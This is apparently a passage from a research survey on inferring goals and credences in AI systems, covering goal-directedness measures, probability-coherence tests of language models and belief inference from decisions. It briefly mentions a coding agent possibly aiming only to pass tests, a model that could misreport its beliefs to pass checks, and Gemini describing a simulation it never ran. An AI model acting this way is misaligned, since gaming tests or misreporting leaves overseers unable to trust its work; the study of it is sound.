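The random assistant's 32% doesn't mean that it partly has a goal, because neither kind of explanation predicts its answers better than chance. A fair coin would also produce any given list of 20 answers with a probability of 1 in 1.05 million. Orseau and colleagues found the same thing when their triangle moved at random for 100 steps. Their formula gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, but both models predicted its path slightly worse than assigning equal probability to four moves at every step.

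We got the swayed assistant's result only because we thought of trigger words. If we had considered only the device with 20 habits, the swayed and random assistants would both have scored 21%, and we would not have known that the swayed one was almost perfectly predictable.

Varied decisions are much stronger evidence of a goal than repeated ones. Suppose the steady assistant had answered only the umbrella question, ten times on wet evenings and ten times on dry ones. The probability of its answers would have been 1 in 121 if it had two habits and 1 in 21 if it had the goal. The odds in favour of the goal would then have been less than 6 to 1, compared with about 88,000 to 1 for 20 different decisions. For the same reason, a thermostat, which repeats one kind of decision, gives much weaker evidence of a goal than a person, who makes many kinds.

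The calculation assumes that the assistant's beliefs match the weather data, because we used that data to decide which answer was better. An assistant that sincerely but wrongly put the chance of rain at 10% would therefore appear not to care much about its user. Orseau and colleagues allow in principle for agents that are unsure about the world and learn about it, but in their grid experiments they worked out the best moves from the actual map. An assistant that gave the worse answer all 20 times would also score 1 in 21, the same as the steady one, because ε can be anything up to 1. With only two options, an agent that always fails at a goal behaves the same as an agent with the opposite goal, which is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

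### Better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a device. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function, with whatever degree of competence fits best. For a single decision, the prediction takes this form:

P(action) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action)

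The number β measures competence. At 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain, and with a large negative β the worst one does. For a given average utility, this is the most random way of choosing that achieves it, so the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

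MEG = the average of [log P(action) − log(1 ÷ number of options)], using the β that makes it largest

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives this a probability of 80%, so the average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random would give log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. In our trial, if every decision matters equally to the user, the steady assistant scores 0.69 per decision for the goal of sparing the user trouble, and the random and swayed assistants both score 0.

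A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They add that anyone who objects can negate the scores of systems that do worse than chance, though this only helps someone who has already chosen which goal to test.

The measure correctly gives Dennett's lectern a score of 0, even for the goal of staying where it is, because a system with only one option scores log 1, which is 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal that its decisions can't affect, and multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score.

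When the goal is unknown, the observer chooses some features of the world, such as where the mouse ends up, and looks for the utility function over those features that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this with an agent that had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff. When they lengthened the official goal from one square to four, the agent's score for it fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The best score for any goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the official goal, so a narrower goal explained its movements better.

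The measure's weak point is the choice of features. If the features include the system's own actions, every system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score, by Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. If the observer leaves out the feature that the system's goal depends on, the score may be much too low.

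The score also covers only the situations the system actually encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of the grid and get very different scores. A high MEG therefore does not guarantee that the same goal will predict behaviour in new situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the situation deliberately, as with the sceptical dog owner, but leave this to later work.

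### All the minds that would fit

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which combinations of beliefs and goals fit a system's behaviour at all, rather than which explain it best. They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. They pair this policy with what they call a teleo-environment, an imaginary world that receives the system's actions, returns sensory inputs, and at each step may or may not register a success. The system never sees the success signal. An observer may treat the system as believing that it is in that world and wanting success there if no other policy would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

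For example, suppose that a system's first step has a 0.9 probability of success. If the step succeeds, the system ends up in world X, and if it fails, in world Y. The system can't tell which world it is in. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring the first. If the goal is to succeed at least once, the best policy is to choose B, because that makes at least one success certain, while choosing A leaves the probability at 0.9.

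An observer who saw only the second step might say that the system believes it is in Y, although Y is by far the less likely world. McGregor and colleagues show that the beliefs we ascribe after each step can always follow Bayes' rule, provided the system updates as if it hadn't yet succeeded. The goal therefore partly shapes the beliefs in such an interpretation. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that whenever one of these interpretations fits, there is also at least one in which the beliefs follow Bayes' rule in the ordinary way.

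Every system fits some teleo-environment, even if it is only one in which all policies do equally well. A stricter test would require a world in which the system's policy is the only best one. The random assistant fails this test because a policy that tosses a coin is a mixture of policies that don't, and each of those would do just as well. But every system that never acts at random passes, because the observer can always imagine a world in which the smallest departure from what the system does guarantees failure. This is Shah's argument with a strange belief in place of a strange desire. The swayed assistant passes as easily as the steady one. The observer need only suppose it believes that disaster will follow if it ever recommends an umbrella to someone who has complained about carrying one.

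McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, since no special kind of behaviour marks out agents. It does rule out identifying agents by asking only whether *some* goal fits. But Orseau and colleagues ask whether goals from a limited list predict the behaviour better than devices do, and the swayed assistant fails that test badly. Their result depends on the list, however. McGregor and colleagues avoid this problem, but they admit that their framework can't determine which of the permitted interpretations is better or more natural. They suspect the answer involves limits on memory and thought. Some of these limits can change what counts as rational. For example, a driver who can't remember which turnings he has passed may do best to choose at random, like a good player of rock-paper-scissors.

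The three approaches treat a robot that twitches in a fixed rhythm differently. For Orseau and colleagues, evidence for a goal is that it predicts behaviour better than a reaction does, and the robot is a device because a short rule predicts every twitch. MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour, so it is 0 for any goal that twitching can't affect, and as high as possible if the observer allows goals about the twitches themselves. McGregor and colleagues require only that behaviour be consistent with doing the best thing, so the robot may be a perfectly rational agent that believes its life depends on the rhythm. Only the comparison with a reaction would show that the swayed assistant is better explained without goals.

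Applying any of this to a chatbot is difficult because someone must first specify which features of the world its goals might concern. Agents that edit files and run programs are easier, because their actions change something besides the conversation. Smith and colleagues also suggest studying such agents, because their actions can contradict what they say. An observer might suspect that a programming agent wants its user's software to work, that it only wants the automatic tests to pass, or that it wants nothing and copies the most common repair for that kind of bug. On most tasks, all three would lead to the same edit. To distinguish them, the observer would have to find a bug that the tests don't catch and the common repair doesn't fix, write down what each explanation predicts, and then run the agent.

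## Whether language models' probabilities hang together

To test a chatbot's goals, an observer must first decide what those goals might concern. Its credences are easier to test against one another, because the rules of probability fix how they should fit together whatever the chatbot wants and whatever turns out to be true. Researchers have mostly tested these rules:

| Rule | In symbols | Example |
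|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 70% for rain goes with 30% for no rain |
| Additivity | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B can't both happen | 30% for light rain and 40% for heavy rain make 70% for rain |
| Monotonicity | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A can't happen without B | Heavy rain is no more likely than rain |
| Extensionality | P(A) = P(A′), if A and A′ describe the same event | "Rain tomorrow" is as likely as "a wet day tomorrow" |
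| Bayes' rule | new P(H) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E) | If dark clouds precede 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, they should raise an even chance of rain to 80% |

Philosophers often defend these rules by showing that a gambler who breaks them can be led into a guaranteed loss. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. If it bets by its credences, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, a trader could buy the two tickets from it for 80 cents and collect $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. An assistant that refused every bet would lose no money, but its credences would still be inconsistent.

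### Whether the rules apply to language models at all

Inconsistency is a fault only in some things. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the irrational from the arational. Something is irrational if it falls short of the norms of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if those norms don't apply to it, as with a toaster.

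Hofweber and colleagues argue that beliefs are supposed to be true, so someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Pre-training, the first stage in making a language model, adjusts it to predict how text continues, so its internal states are supposed to help it match the text. People often contradict one another in writing, so a pre-trained model that gave more than 50% probability both to a claim and to its denial might be predicting text well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model that has only been pre-trained has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Developers usually then train the model further on human ratings of its answers. If those ratings reward truthfulness, the model's states may acquire truth as an aim, and they should then also be consistent.

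A theorem by the philosopher James Joyce links truth and consistency. We can score credences by squaring the distance of each from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adding the squares, so that lower is better. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while credences of 0.5 in each score 0.50. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that obey them and score better however things turn out. Anything that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid inconsistent credences, even if it never bets.

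To apply this to a model, we have to know what its credences are. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probability the model gives to all the ways of agreeing with the probability it gives to all the ways of disagreeing:

credence in p = agreement ÷ (agreement + disagreement)

If 45% of the probability goes to "yes" and its equivalents, 15% to "no" and its equivalents, and the rest to evasions, the credence is 45/60, or 0.75. They acknowledge that this wouldn't work for a model that lies. Most of the studies below ask the model to state a number instead.

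The argument about training is less secure than the theorem. People who rate answers reward what they think is true, as Hofweber and colleagues admit. Some consistency also seems to arise without any training for truthfulness. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models that had only been pre-trained, and the larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' rule more closely. An interpretationist will see that as some evidence of belief, whatever the training was for. Still, the argument explains why an inconsistent answer from a chatbot is hard to interpret, since the chatbot may have failed to aim at the truth or may have imitated human inconsistency.

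### A coherent opinion behind incoherent answers

The best-known early test used four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave them 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They asked separately for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "rainy and cold" or "rainy or cold". They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero, for example:

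- P(rainy) + P(cold) − P(rainy and cold) − P(rainy or cold)
- P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) − P(rainy or cold)

The results often weren't zero, and they followed a pattern that psychologists have also found in people. Sums with as many pluses as minuses, like the top one, averaged close to zero, while sums with an extra plus, like the bottom one, came out too high. Larger models were more consistent, but none was perfectly consistent.

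One explanation is that a model starts from coherent probabilities but reports figures closer to 50%. Suppose its underlying probabilities are 0.5 for rainy, 0.2 for cold but not rainy, and 0.7 for either, which are coherent because 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If every report is 0.8 times the underlying figure plus 0.1, the model will state 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, and the bottom sum will come to 0.10 rather than 0. The distortions cancel in the top sum. An interpreter who knew about this distortion could correct for it and recover coherent credences from the incoherent answers.

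Anyone using this result to ascribe credences to models needs to be careful, because a model that answered 50% to everything would produce the same pattern in a more extreme form, with 0.5 for the bottom sum. Zhu and Griffiths also found that their data couldn't separate this explanation from a rival one, in which random noise corrupts the answers. A pull towards the middle preserves normalisation (0.7 and 0.3 become 0.66 and 0.34, which still add up to one), so it can't explain why Imel and Qi's Qwen3-4B gave pairs of exclusive claims an average total of 1.18.

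### Changing credences when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule is more demanding than the other rules because it covers what a system would think after learning something. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of getting a model to take in evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) explain in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that the standard of comparison came from the model itself. The model gave starting probabilities for four hypotheses and the likelihood of the evidence under each. Bayes' rule combines these figures into the probabilities the model ought to reach. Chen and colleagues call the model's shortfall from these probabilities the information processing gap.

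Some of the methods left almost no gap, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rule of thumb often did better on the task than exact calculation. Suppose an assistant thinks rain and no rain equally likely, and says that dark clouds precede 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. By its own figures, seeing dark clouds should raise its credence in rain to 90%. If the true figures are 60% and 40%, the right answer is 60%. An assistant that answered 65% would be inconsistent but nearly right. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' stated account of how evidence arises is mistaken. For an interpreter, this means that the assistant's figures for clouds may be the unreliable ones, and that 65% may be the better guide to what it has learned about rain.

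Filbry and colleagues used two games to test how models update their probabilities. In Twenty Questions, a model had to identify an animal, and they checked its probabilities against its own judgements of how well each animal fit each answer. In the other game, the model had to identify one of eight invented proteins from six experiments. It received the full statistics of the invented world, so each protein had a single correct probability at every step.

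Five open models played without reasoning, so they had to give their probabilities immediately, with no working. All five soon drifted far from Bayes' rule. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would give in the same game. In a small example with four proteins, one result made the correct probabilities 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning, favoured the right protein but with far too little confidence, giving 64.3% and 35.7%.

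With reasoning switched on, the same model got 96.7% and 3.3% exactly. Three of the five models had a reasoning mode, and all three improved greatly. On the protein game they came close to the correct probabilities throughout, and in Twenty Questions Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Even with reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on a harder protein game that can't be solved with a simple formula. In one example it described running a simulation it had no way to run, and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. Once it could run Python code, it wrote the simulation properly and got 27%.

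So how well a model updates depends heavily on whether it can work through the calculation first. When people work out odds on paper and go on to rely on the result, we say they have changed their minds. It would be odd to hold a model to a higher standard by objecting that it is only doing sums and has no credence to revise.

### One conversation or several

The same researchers also looked for Dutch books in forecasts about real events. They took questions from ForecastBench, a public collection, and wrote variants that the rules of probability link to the originals. There were ten scenarios each for normalisation, monotonicity and extensionality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B answered every question in a separate chat, and then answered the related questions one after another in a single chat. These are some of Gemini's answers from separate chats:

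| Rule broken | One question | A related question |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? 35% | Will it not do so? 88% |
| Monotonicity | When October 2026 ends, will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass? 60% | 75% or more? 80% |
| Extensionality | Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? 10% |

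A trader could exploit the Donbass answers by selling Gemini the 75% ticket for 80 cents and buying the 70% ticket from it for 60 cents. Gemini would immediately lose 20 cents and could never recover it, because the 75% ticket pays only when the trader's 70% ticket does too.

When the models answered in separate chats, more than half the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Gemini and Gemma were both using reasoning, so reasoning alone had not made their answers agree across separate chats.

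The rates for separate chats probably overstate the incoherence. Filbry and colleagues count any discrepancy as a violation, however small, so Gemini's 50% for a Democratic win in 2028 and 55% against counts as much as its answers about Taiwan. They set the temperature at 0.7, so sampling could produce a violation even if the model's typical answers obeyed the rule. Some of the paired questions are also not quite equivalent. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the second is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. Courts can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% are sensible, although the paper lists them as a violation.

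Newer models can do much better across separate conversations, at least when the prompt supplies the evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability, which follows from the rules above. In one problem, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the reader must judge from its record whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful. The right probabilities are 25.8% that the paper is careful, 11.4% for closure if it is, and 37.4% for closure if it isn't. The overall probability of closure must then be

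0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Each model gave its five or more probabilities in separate calls, so it never saw its other answers. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer was 1.5 percentage points away from the one implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's was 1.9 points away. The probabilities each model gave to a set of alternatives nearly always added up to one.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate discrepancies that change with the wording from those that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average. GLM's discrepancies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but part of Gemini's persisted across all three wordings. In every model, larger discrepancies went with less accurate answers.

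When the prompt gave all the numbers, agreement shows mainly that the models can calculate, since they could reach the same answer without having had an opinion beforehand. The more informative problems described the evidence only in words such as "usually", so the model had to turn words into numbers afresh on each call. On the hardest of these, the discrepancies were equivalent to about four percentage points near the middle of the scale for GPT-6.1 Sol and about six for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with about 20 for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 therefore seem to weigh evidence in a stable way. These two studies don't show how much of the improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from better models and how much from having the evidence in the prompt.

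### A settled credence or a remembered answer

A model that has just put a Democratic win at 50% can subtract that answer from 100% to get the probability of the alternative, without having any opinion about American politics. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models contradict themselves across conversations because they lack a lasting common representation, and that seeing their earlier answers is enough to restore consistency. If so, consistency within one conversation is weak evidence that the model had a credence before anyone asked.

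Asking the questions in the opposite order would help to resolve this. If Gemini had a settled credence, the order shouldn't matter. If it anchors on its first answer, a chat that opened with 55% against a Democratic win should continue with 45% for one, even if a chat that opened with the other question gave 50% for a win. Each chat would still obey the rules of probability. A researcher could also change the model's earlier answer to 20% and see whether it corrects that figure or simply replies 80%.

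The evidence so far suggests that order matters. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the order of questions substantially affected the probabilities that people, and especially models, reported after seeing evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* found that when a model answers the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view, its probabilities drift at first. This drift is hard to reconcile with a credence that was fixed from the start, since the model learns nothing new about the question by repeating itself.

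*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes treating a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, rather than as holding a single view. That would fit the forecasts quite well. Each conversation might reflect one view throughout, so that answers agree within a chat but conflict between chats. The idea is testable because, if each view were coherent, averages over many chats would also obey the rules. Passing that test wouldn't be enough, since the random rain assistant's averages also add up to one.

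A credence formed in conversation can still be real. People who have never thought about a question often make up their minds when someone asks. If a model says 50% and that figure then affects what else it says and does in the conversation, it is reasonable to ascribe the credence to that conversation from then on, but not to the trained model or to the conversation before the model gave the figure. An effect on the model's decisions matters more than an effect on its next answer that only makes the probabilities add up to 100%, which is not enough to justify ascribing the credence.

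### Beliefs that don't obey the rules

Breaking the rules of probability doesn't show that a system has no beliefs, since people all break them too and still have beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent as probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues also leave the rules out of their definition of credence, so on their account a model may have a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, though it would be irrational. *BASIL* (2025) is more cautious, and uses "belief" only for the probabilities that a model states, without assuming that they match anything inside it.

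Inconsistent answers do rule out ascribing an exact probability. Gemini gave a 50% chance that the Democrats would win and a 55% chance that they wouldn't. The second answer implies a 45% chance of a win, so we can say that Gemini thinks the race is roughly even. Its answers about Taiwan imply probabilities of 35% and 12% for the same event, which support only "probably not". We can ascribe a belief only as precisely as the answers agree, as we do with people who call something "likely" but couldn't choose between 70% and 80%.

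Gemini put the probability of a deadly conflict between India and Pakistan at 3% under one wording and 10% under another. Both figures mean "unlikely", so the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether Gemini rates the conflict as likely. But an insurer that used Gemini to price cover against such a conflict would charge more than three times as much under the second wording as under the first.

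## Whether one belief explains many decisions

A model's probabilities can be inconsistent and still guide its decisions. Similarly, a person who gives a different chance of rain each time a friend asks may still carry an umbrella on the days it is needed. Researchers have therefore begun to compare the probabilities they elicit from models with the decisions the models make.

### Two conditions on a stated belief

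*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* sets out two conditions that a stated probability should meet if it is the belief behind an agent's decisions. The researchers ask a model how likely something is and, in a separate conversation, ask it for a decision about the same case, so that neither answer can influence the other. They assume nothing about the model's goals.

One condition is sufficiency: the agent's stated probability should reflect everything it knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose an assistant puts the chance of rain at 70% on 100 evenings, and it rains after 70 of them. The assistant recommends an umbrella on 80 of the evenings, and it rains after 64 of those. It advises against one on the other 20, and it rains after only 6. The chance of rain was therefore 80% when the assistant recommended an umbrella and 30% when it advised against one. Sufficiency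 fails here because the advice contained information about the weather that the stated 70% left out.

The other condition, monotonicity, is that the agent's choices should shift towards options that are worth more in the rain as the stated probability of rain rises. With two options, this means recommending the umbrella more often. With three or more, it must be possible to assign each option a score for how much better it is in rain than in dry weather, so that the average score of the agent's choices never falls as the probability rises.

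The random rain assistant meets the sufficiency condition, because neither its figures nor its advice have anything to do with the weather. Taken together, though, the conditions are as demanding as a test of this kind can be. The paper proves that an agent meets both exactly when its reports and decisions match those of some roughly rational agent that really holds the stated belief. A roughly rational agent here is one that picks each option a with a probability qₐ, and sets these probabilities to maximise

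Σ qₐ × (expected utility of a) − C(q)

where C is a penalty that allows for noise, caution or a reluctance to depart from habit. The utilities may depend on the action and the outcome but not on the individual case, since otherwise a made-to-measure goal like Shah's would fit any decisions at all. Meeting both conditions shows only that the data haven't ruled the belief out. A sophisticated enough model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

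The researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, a fever or, in crying infants, colic. They used 200 cases from each of the four sources, with five repetitions. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

In all 16 combinations of model and condition, the decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, though usually only a little. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama. Correcting the probabilities for general over- or underconfidence didn't remove the extra information. The models did better on monotonicity. Nine combinations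 met this requirement strictly, six were compatible with a weaker version that allows choices to stay level, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated it.

The same models often broke the probability axioms, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on the axioms. This can happen because a decision may use only one of the conflicting probabilities. Suppose an assistant always overestimates the chance of rain by ten percentage points, so its probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 110%. If it recommends an umbrella whenever its figure for rain is above 30%, the weather affects its advice only through that figure, and it passes both decision tests. The conflict would cause problems only in decisions that involve both figures, such as whether to bet on each outcome.

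Failing the sufficiency test may also be less serious than it sounds, because an assistant with only one belief can fail it. Suppose an assistant has a settled credence of 0.65 but says 60% on one occasion and 70% on another. Its advice may follow the credence more closely than either figure does, and would then contain information that the stated figures lack. To allow for this, we would have to treat a stated probability as an imperfect measurement of the belief instead of as the belief itself.

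### Inferring a belief from sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden quantity, or latent belief, and infer it from many answers, much as an examiner infers a student's ability from many questions. They then check whether the belief predicts answers they didn't use to infer it.

They tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra. The models worked on 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, they considered whether patients from a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. In another, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average response. For each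 case, every model gave 16 answers:

| Kind of answer | Number per case | Example for a kidney patient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood on a five-point scale | 1 | "Somewhat unlikely" |
| Range containing the probability | 1 | 13.02% to less than 29.72% |
| Decision with no rule given | 1 | Screen the patient or not |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 10% |
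| Bet | 4 | Win 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with stated costs of error | 4 | Missing a case costs 9 times as much as a needless screening |

For the 13 yes-or-no decisions, the latent belief z predicts the answer by the equation

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β × logit(z), with β above 0

Here a = 1 is the action that suits the event, such as screening a patient who has the disease. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Each prompt has its own α and β, which together fix a threshold, the credence at which the model is equally likely to choose either action. A larger β makes the model's behaviour change more sharply around that threshold. Suppose an assistant's threshold for recommending an umbrella is a 20% chance of rain, or odds of 1 to 4. If its credence in rain is 50%, the odds are four times as high as at the threshold. It will recommend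 the umbrella 80% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 3.

Smolin and Wilder need some such restriction because a single number can have any number of decimal places. An observer could let a belief of 0.1011… stand for "yes, no, yes, yes" and so on, so a single "belief" could reproduce any set of answers. Their equation prevents this by requiring a higher belief to make every action more likely. If all 13 thresholds were perfectly sharp, one belief could produce at most 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns of answers.

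For each model and domain, they estimated α and β from one set of cases and tested the predictions on another. In each test case, they inferred the belief from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred the belief from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction put in the right order, counting only pairs where the model's answers differed. Guessing scores 0.5.

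For highly capable models, the index was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general ability. Representing the latent belief with two numbers instead of one made almost no difference for any model in any domain, and neither did allowing a more flexible relationship between belief and action.

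The researchers also tested whether the inferred belief was sufficient, and found that once they took it into account, the decisions of highly capable models contained little further information about the truth. This test is easier to pass than the one for stated probabilities, because the inferred belief already draws on the decisions.

A model can score high even if its answers disagree numerically, because each prompt has its own α and β. The divided rain assistant, for example, could score high if its stated chance of rain, its price for the ticket and its advice about the umbrella all changed with the weather from evening to evening. One latent belief would then predict all three, even if the price was always too low for the stated chance. To detect this mismatch, an observer needs decisions for which the right threshold is known.

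### The same decision in three framings

Smolin and Wilder wrote the decisions with rules in matching sets of three. Let p be the probability that a patient has kidney disease, and r a number chosen by the researchers:

- *Threshold.* The model should screen the patient if p is at least 1/(r + 1).
- *Bet.* The model can win r points if the patient has the disease, at the risk of losing 1 point if not. The average gain is rp − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1).
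- *Costs of error.* A missed case costs r times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, the average cost is rp without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening is better when p is above 1/(r + 1).

The values of r were 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. An agent that cares only about average gains and losses should make the same choice in all three framings.

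GPT-5.6 Terra came close to this, switching from one action to the other at beliefs near the instructed thresholds in every framing. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B switched further from the thresholds, and weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. A dislike of gambling could explain that, but Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that they don't hold directly as probabilities. They may be like a doctor who can say which of two patients is more likely to be ill, but whose percentages mean little.

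The matched framings also allow a harder test of prediction. In place of a separate α and β for each prompt, Smolin and Wilder used one pair for all of them and added the instructed threshold, τ:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They fitted this equation to two of the framings and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with the three domains. They also changed both at once. For the most capable models, the concordance index stayed close to 1 and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. So an observer who had only seen such a model screen patients and judge werewolves could predict its bets on survey experiments, given a few of its other answers about the same experiment. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

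With the best models, an observer hardly needs so many answers, because the probability that the model stated when asked directly gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all its other answers together. This percentage compares improvements over guessing, which has a concordance index of 0.50. For example, if all the other answers gave an index of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.86, the share would be 0.36 ÷ 0.40, or 90%.

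Models seem to be worse at reporting why they made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four qualities such as safety. A simple formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted about 80% of its new ones. But when the model named the quality that had mattered most, its answer matched the formula only 61% of the time. Even that isn't impressive, because sometimes only one or two of the four qualities favoured the chosen option, which left few plausible answers. The formula may not capture what drove a choice either, but an observer should still trust a strong model more when it gives a figure such as "15%" than when it gives a reason such as "safety".

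### Different reasoning, different beliefs

Every prompt in the main experiment restated the case and told the model to reason before answering. A belief that predicts all 16 answers is therefore something that separate runs of the model on the same case have in common. Smolin and Wilder ran another experiment to find out how far the runs diverge once reasoning has started.

The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each domain. For each case, the model wrote five separate passages of reasoning about how likely the event was, without being told to settle on a number. They then returned to the end of each passage and asked for a probability five times. This produced 750 answers for each model in each domain.

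Typically, about half the variation in the answers to a single case came from which passage of reasoning preceded them, and the rest was among answers that followed the same passage. These shares don't measure how large the total variation was. If all the answers about a patient fell between 18% and 22%, it would hardly matter which passage the model had written.

In a further test, the model wrote 20 passages for each case and answered all 16 prompts after each one. Smolin and Wilder predicted its decisions from its probability answers, and vice versa, using answers that followed either the same passage or a different one. Answers from a different passage were still useful, but answers from the same passage generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better.

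It makes sense to ascribe a belief partly to the trained model and partly to the instance. Two instances that read the same patient's notes will tend to reach similar conclusions, because they learned the same things in training. But an instance whose reasoning points to kidney disease will answer and decide accordingly, while another may not. Error-incoherence would count these differences as variance, even though they follow from each instance's reasoning.

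### Acting on a belief or following instructions

Twelve of the 13 decisions came with a threshold, a set of payoffs, or penalties for error, so strong models may have done well only because they are good at following instructions.

This explanation still requires a belief. A model can apply the instruction "screen if the probability is at least 10%" only if it has some estimate to compare with 10%, and its decisions will agree across prompts only if it reaches similar estimates each time. But the explanation does call into question whether the belief guides the model when nobody has told it how to choose.

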